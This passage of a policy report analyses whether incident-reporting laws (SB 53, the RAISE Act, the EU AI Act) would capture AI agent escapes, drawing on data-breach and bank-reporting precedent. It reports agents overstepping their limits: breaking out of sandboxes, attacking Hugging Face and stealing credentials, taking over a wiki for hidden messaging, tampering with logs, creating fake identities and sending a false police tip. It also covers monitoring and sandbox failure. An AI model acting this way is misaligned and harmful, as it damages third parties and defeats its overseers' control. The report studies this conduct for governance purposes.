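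These figures point to a weakness in Takáts's model, which treats a report as only an alarm. A real report also contains names, accounts and a description of what happened. Investigators and other officials searched FinCEN's data more than 63 million times in fiscal 2025. A report that nobody read when it arrived may help when its subject becomes a suspect three years later. Extra reports do much less damage to a searchable archive than to a warning system, where someone has to read each one promptly.

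The US government is nevertheless trying to reduce defensive filing. Hurley complained that banks also spent time documenting decisions not to file, so not filing took work too. In October 2025 regulators confirmed that banks do not have to document these decisions, according to the credit union regulator (NCUA, 2025). This removes one reason to file needless reports, but it also leaves auditors with less to check, as happens in breach law when organisations do not document their risk-of-harm decisions.

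FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform in April. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, if a bank has set up a proper anti-laundering programme, regulators would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" in running it. That would lower the expected penalty for a single missed report, as Takáts recommended. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported that the reform was still a proposal in October, and that critics and supporters disagreed about whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

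### A separate heading for uncertain reports

Companies listed on American stock markets also over-reported when the trigger was vague. Since December 2023, most of them have had to disclose "material" cyber incidents, roughly those that would matter to investors, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They use Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public notice of important company news. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it must not delay that decision unreasonably.

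In the first five months of Item 1.05, many companies filed under it while stating they had not yet decided whether the incident was material, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024). Some later concluded it was not. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Clarifies Confusion Concerning Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* attributes the early filings to confusion about when the duty to report begins and to fear of blame for reporting late.

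In May 2024 Gerding, the head of the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for cybersecurity incidents they had judged material. He asked them to disclose other incidents under a different heading, such as Item 8.01, which covers other news. Otherwise, he explained in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), investors might mistake minor incidents for material ones, or the reverse. He did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure. A company that later decides an incident is material must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days.

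Using two headings is a simple way to ease the problem that Takáts described. A company can show how serious it thinks an incident is, so uncertain reports no longer make the serious ones harder to spot. The headings do not improve companies' judgements, and a company could use the second one to play down a serious incident.

In April 2026, financial trade groups urged the SEC to go further and abolish Item 1.05. They argued in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that the older disclosure rules were adequate. Trade associations have also argued that the duty leads companies to disclose prematurely and exposes them to lawsuits over incomplete information, according to a summary on freewritings.law. They have an interest in lighter duties, but the early filings support their complaint about premature disclosure.

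### The incentive not to look

An organisation cannot report what it has not noticed, so a reporting duty can let it save money by not detecting incidents. Suppose an operator's agents escape ten times a year. Basic monitoring catches two escapes, and better monitoring would catch eight. If each report costs €50,000, better monitoring adds €300,000 a year in reporting costs, on top of the cost of the monitoring itself. If the law punishes only the failure to report known escapes, the operator pays no penalty for the eight that basic monitoring misses. It may still want to monitor its agents to protect its own systems, but it has less reason to look for harm to other people.

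The same problem could discourage companies from searching old records, as Anthropic did. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report.

One remedy is to punish missed escapes too. If an audit had a 10% chance of finding each one and the penalty was €1 million, each missed escape would cost the operator €100,000 on average, twice the cost of reporting it. Better monitoring would then save €300,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of the monitoring itself. Laube and Böhme's audits unfairly punish honest ignorance as well as concealment, but this stops firms from gaining by not looking.

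A fairer rule might penalise organisations for inadequate monitoring. American bank rules roughly do this by penalising banks that lack procedures to detect and report suspicious activity. But Takáts points out that regulators judge those procedures by whether the bank caught the cases that later proved suspicious. A bank with sensible procedures can therefore still be penalised if it is unlucky.

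Reporting duties could also push firms too far in the other direction. A companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), models firms that divide their security budget between preventing breaches and detecting them. The model suggests mandatory reporting leads firms to spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, though some enforcement practices may shift their priorities back towards prevention. Neither this model nor Takáts's measures how often real organisations choose not to look.

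### What a regulator can change

Raising the penalty is the simplest change, but it affects serious and trivial events alike. In the hospital and contact form example, a €50 million penalty would make the operator report the theft without any audits. Under the vague law, it would also raise the expected penalty for hiding the junk message to €250,000. More audits have the same drawback and cost public money, although they also find events directly.

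A clearer trigger removes the reason to report trivial events, but organisations can plan to avoid it. American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers split large deposits into smaller ones. Regulators therefore added a vaguer duty to report suspicious activity. An operator might arrange its tests so that an escape falls just outside a precise definition.

Laube and Böhme want reporting to be cheap so that firms do not hide breaches, while Takáts wants it to be expensive enough to discourage needless reports. A regulator can do some of both, because the cost of reporting a grave event comes mostly from publicity and lawsuits, while the cost of reporting a trivial one is mostly staff time. If confidentiality reduced the cost of reporting the hospital theft from €2 million to €300,000, the operator would report it even without audits. Requiring a proper account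 of what happened would add little to that cost but might discourage some trivial reports. Only a clearer trigger or a smaller expected penalty would stop the defensive report about the contact form, which is worth filing at any cost below €50,000.

A regulator's capacity determines how many needless reports it can tolerate. FinCEN receives about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day, far too many for its staff to study closely, but 464 agencies can search them. A tiny fraction of that number would overwhelm an office that has to read every report and phone the operator the same day.

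## How far does the evidence on data breaches carry over to AI agents?

Laws on reporting AI incidents are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so legislators have to use evidence from older fields. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends California's breach law, which the state has amended several times, as a model for keeping AI triggers up to date. But escapes differ from breaches in ways that make reporting both easier and harder to enforce.

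### The operator's own agent is the intruder

When hackers break into a company, the victim must report the breach, but after an escape the intruder is the operator's own agent. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that US federal guidance treats the AI system as the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a system or its data is the target. If legislators copied a breach law unchanged, Hugging Face would have to report the theft of its users' credentials, but OpenAI, which had the agents' records, would not. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), most of the known attacks exposed no personal data, so often nobody would have to report.

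Many breaches are also the reporter's own fault, but most of those are small mistakes, such as misaddressed letters, and admitting them does little damage to the reporter. Admitting an escape can do far more harm. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of a federal incident database argued instead that a company that takes part in a well-designed reporting system can show a court that it acted responsibly. That may be true for minor escapes, but after a serious one the operator probably has a stronger reason to stay silent than most breached companies do.

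However, an operator often has a detailed record of what the intruder did, which a hacked company rarely has. An auditor who could read the agents' transcripts and the staff's messages about them could often tell whether the operator had hidden an escape or missed it. Auditors in Laube and Böhme's model cannot tell the difference.

The victim may also disclose the incident first, as Hugging Face did. In October, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a small testing firm, attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts on the same day. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) attributes this openness to each side's certainty that the other would publish. But many victims don't notice an attack, and those that do may not know whose agent was responsible. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting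 Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace agents. Tracing would make concealment riskier even if fines stayed the same.

### A few developers and very many runs

The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, while frontier AI laws apply to only a handful of developers, which makes them much easier to enforce. An AI regulator could audit every frontier developer, rather than carry out the tens of thousands of audits in Laube and Böhme's German example. Frontier developers are also unlikely to be unaware of the law, whereas ignorance of the law probably held down the early Dutch figures. However, a change in one developer's reporting habits could double a country's count, so trends in the count would be less informative.

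*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) objects to rules that cover only a few developers. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot easily observe incidents. If a law covered every business that runs an agent, the data breach evidence on unawareness and on differences between countries would apply with little change.

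Even a few developers can produce many events. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents led to about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). At that rate, one company would have about 2,400 a year, close to the number of breach reports Spain's regulator received in 2025. An escalation is only an alert that someone passed on for review, so many were probably not escapes.

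The same flaw can also recur across thousands of runs. In Anthropic's July search, about one test run in 23,500 involved a break-in. If every run carried that risk independently, a developer would have a 35% chance of at least one break-in over 10,000 runs and a 99% chance over 100,000. But as Bouke (2026) points out in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, runs that share a model or a faulty sandbox are not independent. In four of the six runs behind Anthropic's figure, the agent attacked the same company. A developer might therefore see no escapes for months and then hundreds from one fault.

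*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among its unresolved questions whether such repeats count as one incident or many. The duplicate reports about Dutch IT suppliers show that breach law has a milder version of this problem.

### Who can use the report?

Someone who receives a breach notice can freeze their credit, but a member of the public who learns that an agent left its sandbox can do almost nothing. Escape reports are mainly useful to regulators, other developers and the third parties whose systems the agent entered.

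Like breach victims, third parties affected by an agent's escape need early notice, with enough detail to change passwords or restore deleted records. The notice also has to reach someone who will act on it. Bouke reports that an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June and that OpenAI detected this on 11 August. Fischer and Presta report that the company then waited a month to tell the government and sent its email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

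Other developers may benefit even more. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own break-ins. This is one case, but it shows more directly than any of the breach studies how one organisation's report can help another find a problem. But OpenAI's disclosure was public. A confidential report would have had the same effect only if the regulator had passed the lesson on, and GovAI notes that EU rules do not require developers to share such lessons routinely.

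An expert recipient is probably more important for escapes than for data breaches, because the public can do little with information about an escape. Kesari's finding that identity theft fell where companies had to notify a state regulator is therefore relevant, although he could not tell why it fell. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a report has little value if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. Software registries and cloud hosts could play a role like that of credit agencies, since they can remove a malicious package or close an account.

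### What researchers can measure

Despite their weaknesses, the studies of identity theft could draw on long series of complaints from every state. No similar data exist for escapes. Bouke found only 22 incidents with a primary source between January 2025 and September 2026, and in two of them the agent's actions had no effect outside the sandbox. A count of reports cannot substitute for such data because it would rise with better reporting, as breach counts do.

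Kesari and Bisogni could also compare states because the states' data breach laws differed. But the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, and the same few developers work under all three.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one unless someone measures use separately. Bouke adds that the chance of an escape at each attempt at a task is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits multiplied by the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Suppose one developer's agents try to exceed their limits in 10% of task attempts, and its sandbox blocks 90% of those tries. Another developer's agents do so in only 2% of task attempts, but its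 sandbox blocks only half of the tries. Both have an escape rate of 1%, although the first developer mainly needs better-behaved agents and the second a better sandbox. Incident reports rarely reveal this difference because they describe the successful try and omit the failed ones.

### How quickly "dangerous" changes

A stolen Social Security number is useful to a thief for much the same reasons as in 2003, but California still had to add several kinds of data to the list covered by its breach notification law over the next twelve years. AI changes faster. OpenAI's rating of its leading system's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rose to "medium" within seven months in 2024, according to *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025).

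A trigger may also need to become narrower. Arnold and Llerena expect some events to become less important to report once people understand them well. They want agencies to be able to revise the scope of reporting, and Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar powers, along with expiry dates and regular reviews. California's willingness to amend its law is a good model, but its pace would be too slow for AI agents. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare reports over time, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

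### Is aviation a better guide?

Many writers on AI incidents prefer to learn from aviation. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, used aviation to explain why the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, was needed. According to Bouke, a UN scientific panel has since called for the kind of reporting that aviation and medicine already have.

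Aviation has long learned from near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a system in which NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation also benefits from keeping airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate. It suggests that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

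*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) objects that AI incidents occur in many industries and that AI lacks investigators like aviation's. The first point has less force for frontier developers, whose agents' escapes mostly arise in similar tests, and governments could create the investigators. A more serious difference is that aviation incidents usually have human witnesses, while an escape may go unseen until someone reads the logs. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that US systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, helped by several groups submitting reports.

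Relying on voluntary reporting carries risks. In health care, it missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because fear of penalties discourages candid reports. Breach law is therefore the better guide for compulsory reports of serious escapes, while aviation is the better guide for reports of near misses.

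### Which findings transfer?

The finding that vague wording distorts reporting carries over to AI agents. Vague triggers led banks and listed companies to report too much, but the EU's AI Act may have led AI companies to report too little. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, although it is unclear whether it had to. It did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public software registry, and has not said whether it reported the Australian break-in. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

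Both of OpenAI's responses fit the reporting models. Once the Hugging Face attack was public, OpenAI had little to lose by reporting it. When discovery is unlikely, an operator can also use vague wording as an excuse to say nothing. OpenAI may also have stayed silent about RubyGems because the EU had not yet begun to enforce the Act.

| Finding from breach and bank reporting | Does it transfer? | What is different for escapes |
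|---|---|---|
| Wording is only one influence on report numbers | Yes | One company's habits can dominate the count |
| Vague wording distorts reporting | Yes | It may hide grave escapes as well as bring in trivial reports |
| Reports do more good when they reach an expert | Probably | Other developers and software hosts can also act |
| Companies report less when they judge the harm themselves | In direction, not size | The harm is often on someone else's system, where the operator cannot see it |
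| Audits encourage reporting, in theory | With changes | A regulator could audit every frontier developer |
| One fault can produce many duplicate reports | With changes | The duplicates may come from thousands of runs at one company |
| Lists of what is dangerous go out of date | With changes | They may do so within months |
| Notices help individuals protect themselves | Mostly not | Few individuals can do anything |
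| Breach laws may cut identity theft by a few per cent | No | No comparable measure of harm exists |

Kesari's estimate that identity theft rose after states removed a harm exemption is too uncertain to guide AI law.

### What would test these judgements?

Underreporting could be easier to measure for escapes than for breaches. Nobody could count the breaches that companies hid, but an auditor could take a random sample of a developer's transcripts, find the events that met the trigger and check how many the developer had reported. This would estimate recall directly, at least for runs with complete records. The regulator could estimate precision by recording which reports it found useful.

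Reports would also need to include the number of runs, the attempts the sandbox blocked and whether the agent could have completed its task legitimately. Whether the task was possible can point to a cause, but this detail is missing for nine of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit. In OpenAI's test, 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, add that investigators need activity logs and the agent's written reasoning, which public incident databases usually lack.

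The laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 and set a 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Comparing the three states might show how deadlines affect reporting, but not how triggers do, because all three use the same definition. A regulator could learn more about triggers by changing its own on a set date and sampling transcripts from before and after. To test whether it helps to send reports to experts, the regulator could warn other developers about a reported flaw and record how many found it in their own systems and how soon they fixed it.

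## Would a trigger based on harm catch an escape?

Most of the AI reporting laws in force depend on harm, and few of the 2026 escapes did the kind of harm those laws describe. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that developers in the United States have no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models unless it has already caused concrete harm. The rules on material cyber incidents and personal data breaches may not apply to an escape. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California has since added its own requirement, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027.

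### The American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". The shared definition has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
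- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation meant to provoke such behaviour, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, which include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the control of its developer or user.

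The agents that broke into Hugging Face stole credentials and code but injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements in July and found all of them uncertain.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. However, they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception more likely, because the outside investigation found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. But according to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which analyses a talk OpenAI staff gave in August, concealment was not the main reason OpenAI failed to catch the agents. Some agents apparently recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate.

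The condition about evaluations is easier to meet. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not designed the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

They consider the catastrophic risk element the hardest to satisfy. The financial damage was limited, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. Better hacking skills make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. A regulator could reply that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and that these agents did both. Even so, one break-in is weak evidence of a *material* increase in the risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

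A developer has to report only if all three elements are met. If it thought each had a 60% chance of being met, independently of the others, it would put the chance that it had to report at only about 22%. Merken and Scarcella put the maximum fine under California's law at $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for not reporting would be at most about $216,000, even if the state were certain to find out about the incident.

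The deception category also misses some obvious deception, because the law counts only deception of the model's developer. In the British government's test, an agent created fake identities and edited its earlier posts to look harmless, but it was deceiving a software maintainer and the public.

California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's publication that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report if a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It did not require deception, so the attack would have fitted it better than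 SB 53, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased that risk. In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026).

New York and Illinois will start with the same problem. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no escape had clearly met the shared definition. Implementing rules could help a little, for instance by explaining what counts as deception, but removing a condition from New York's act, such as death or bodily injury, would require an amendment.

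In August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to call for changes to SB 53, a California law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It would limit these incidents to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that get around their developer's own security.

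The word "could" would make this much broader than the present law, because the harm would not need to have happened. The Hugging Face attack would clearly count. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would not count, because it bypassed no security and exposed no secrets. The 19 July break-in at OpenAI itself would not count either, because it had no outside victim.

### The European Union's definition

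The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction counts if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following, as DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

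The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the Hugging Face attack. The best argument that it does is probably that the agents infringed a fundamental right, because they took users' credentials and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The GDPR applies to a breach even when no human attacker was involved (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), but its duty to report falls on the organisation holding the data.

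Two other documents fill part of the gap. The Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, gives them five days to report such a breach. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Both documents in effect add a type of event to a list of harms, and a company can recognise a break-in without first working out how much damage it did.

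OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters argues that the attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. This would be a serious gap, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers disagree about what happens when a sealed test becomes a real attack. The Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model internally might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". The exemption also gives OpenAI a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, if it had already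 put that model on the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It also reported a case in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web, the agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

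Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. He would not say when the wiki report had arrived. The date matters because filing before the researchers went public would suggest that OpenAI interpreted its reporting duty broadly. If it filed afterwards, it had much less to lose by reporting.

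OpenAI reported the wiki case even though no harm had been demonstrated. However, it filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Harm alone may therefore not explain which incidents OpenAI chose to report.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office had held enforcement powers only since 2 August. It sent its first formal requests to AI companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and had contacted more than 30 companies by early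 September.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, a duty separate from reporting serious incidents. The Commission could therefore fine both companies on that ground without deciding whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is a serious incident.

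### The case for waiting until harm occurs

Despite these problems, a harm-based trigger has the advantage of producing few reports, nearly all of them about something that matters. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents alone generates alerts for human review at a rate of about 2,400 a year. A regulator that heard only about events that hurt someone could investigate each one properly, even with a small staff.

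A trigger based on harm can also make the law more certain. A developer, a regulator and a court can all check whether someone has died, whereas the doubts about how American law applies to the Hugging Face case all arise in the one category that does not require harm. A clear trigger removes the main reason for defensive reporting. But this advantage depends on the drafting, because "serious harm to property" is about as open to argument as "significant incident".

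Severe harm is also hard to hide. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, patients and staff would notice even if the operator didn't report it. A harm-based trigger therefore relies less on the operator's honesty in the worst cases. It also lets developers test their agents aggressively without reporting every surprise to the government. A duty to report harmless surprises could lead some to test less, or to look less closely at the results.

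Finally, a government can more easily justify compelling a company to disclose its failures when someone has been hurt. Most people want AI laws to prevent harm, and a law triggered by harm may last longer than one triggered by technical events that few voters understand. But the events of 2026 weaken this argument. Newsom issued his order amid alarm over escapes that had injured nobody, and the Philadelphia police objected strongly to a delay in reporting a tip that their own website had marked as spam.

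### A late report, or none

The main objection to a trigger based on harm is that the report comes after the harm, or never. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law limited to deaths and massive damage gives the government and the public little new information. This is slightly overstated, because victims may know they were attacked but not by whom. Hugging Face was in that position until OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Still, a report that explains a disaster afterward is much less useful than an earlier one that might have prevented it.

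Suppose each escape from a faulty sandbox has a 2% chance of causing reportable harm, independently of the others. On average, the first escape the operator had to report would be the 50th. There is about an even chance that none of the first 34 would be reported, although any of them could have revealed the fault. If the operator stopped using the sandbox after 30 escapes, the regulator would probably never hear of the problem, and other developers with the same design would learn nothing from it.

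A trigger that requires an injury fits badly with what the laws are for. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The law firm Hunton says the Commission gives early detection of risks as one aim of the AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. Such a trigger can still help to hold a company responsible, but it detects a risk only after the risk has caused harm.

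California's deception category drops the requirement of harm, but a developer must decide whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is often impossible without more information, which the report is supposed to provide. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report but require neither. They would also add unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think state laws could cover many more events without much burden, since the required reports contain little more than a date and a short summary.

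### Would a lower bar help?

Legislators could keep a harm-based trigger but lower its threshold to include smaller losses or harm that is likely but has not happened. The table applies four versions of this trigger to two of the 2026 cases. The "early warnings" are the events between late May and early July in which OpenAI's staff found that agents had reached the internet, scanned the research network and taken control of an internal server.

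| When the operator must report | Early warnings at OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in, once OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | British test, on the day of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has died or suffered injury, or a catastrophe has happened | No | No | No |
| A third party has lost data or money | No | Yes | No |
| The operator thinks harm to a third party is likely | Probably not | Yes | Depends on its assessment |
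| An escape has happened, unless the operator can show that harm is unlikely | Probably | Yes | Yes |

A trigger that counted smaller losses would have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, but only from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents and told the victim anyway. The trigger would not have covered the early warnings, which were the only events OpenAI could have reported before the break-in.

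A trigger based on likely harm is meant to catch such warnings, but it depends on the operator's own judgement. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff considered the suspicious scanning and advised that the test could continue. They would presumably have stopped it if they had thought harm to outsiders was likely. An operator that lets a test continue has usually persuaded itself the risk is small, so it is unlikely to report the test as dangerous.

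Data breach notification gives further reason for caution. Risk-of-harm exemptions seem to reduce the number of breaches that become public by about a fifth, and regulators can seldom check whether companies used them honestly. AI operators may judge harm even less accurately than breached companies do, because the damage is on someone else's computers. Even Anthropic, which had its agents' full transcripts, understated the damage in its first account.

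The last version in the table puts the burden of proof on the operator, as the American rule for hospitals has done since 2013 and the GDPR does now. An operator that did not know what its agent had done would have to report the escape, so this version is the most likely of the four to produce a report in time. It would also produce the most reports. Under the GDPR's version, the Dutch regulator receives thousands of reports of misaddressed letters. The EU is now considering whether to stop requiring reports by default for data breaches.

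The number of reports an AI regulator received would depend largely on what counted as evidence that harm was unlikely. The hospital rule lists factors that the organisation must consider, and a rule for agents could do the same. An operator might have to record which systems the agent reached, what credentials it held, whether it contacted outsiders and how quickly staff stopped it. An auditor could then check this record against the transcripts. Most of these facts concern where the agent went and which limits it overcame, and an operator can usually establish them sooner than it can establish the harm.

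## Would a trigger based on what the model can do catch an escape?

A developer often knows what a model can do before the model has harmed anyone. A capability-based trigger would make the developer report a dangerous ability as soon as a model shows it, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack unaided. California came close to adopting such a trigger in 2025. Laws more often use capability, or a rough substitute for it, to decide which developers must report.

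### Deciding who is covered

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual substitute for measuring what the model can do. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). All of these developers must report incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds in its final amendments to the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

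A company can estimate its compute before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply, but it can't know what the model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it. Even so, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy describes compute as, at best, an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look.

In June 2026 a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to build a classified test that measures models' hacking skills directly. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can then choose to give the government early access to them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the definition to the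 classified process. A secret threshold may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a developer could hardly obey a compulsory reporting law that used one unless it could ask the government whether each model was covered, as this order allows.

| Rule | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The developer must report critical safety incidents |
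| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations by default, but regulators may also consider tests of ability, number of users and other measures | The model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Score on a classified hacking test | The developer may give the government early access |
| Draft of SB 53, July 2025 | First time a model reaches a danger threshold | The developer would have had to report the ability itself |

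Only the last of these is a capability-based trigger. The others specify who or what a rule applies to, but not which events are reportable.

### The clause that California dropped

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, agreed in July 2025 to add a fifth kind of critical safety incident, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A developer would have had 15 days to tell the state's attorney general that a model had reached a dangerous capability for the first time. The bill listed four such capabilities:

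- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- conducting or assisting in a cyberattack
- committing what would be a serious crime if a human did it, with limited human intervention
- evading the control of its developer or user

Each developer would have set and published its own thresholds for these, and the committee noted that the leading companies already had some. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong enough to set off an early warning, because a version released within months might make major cyberattacks ten times cheaper. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

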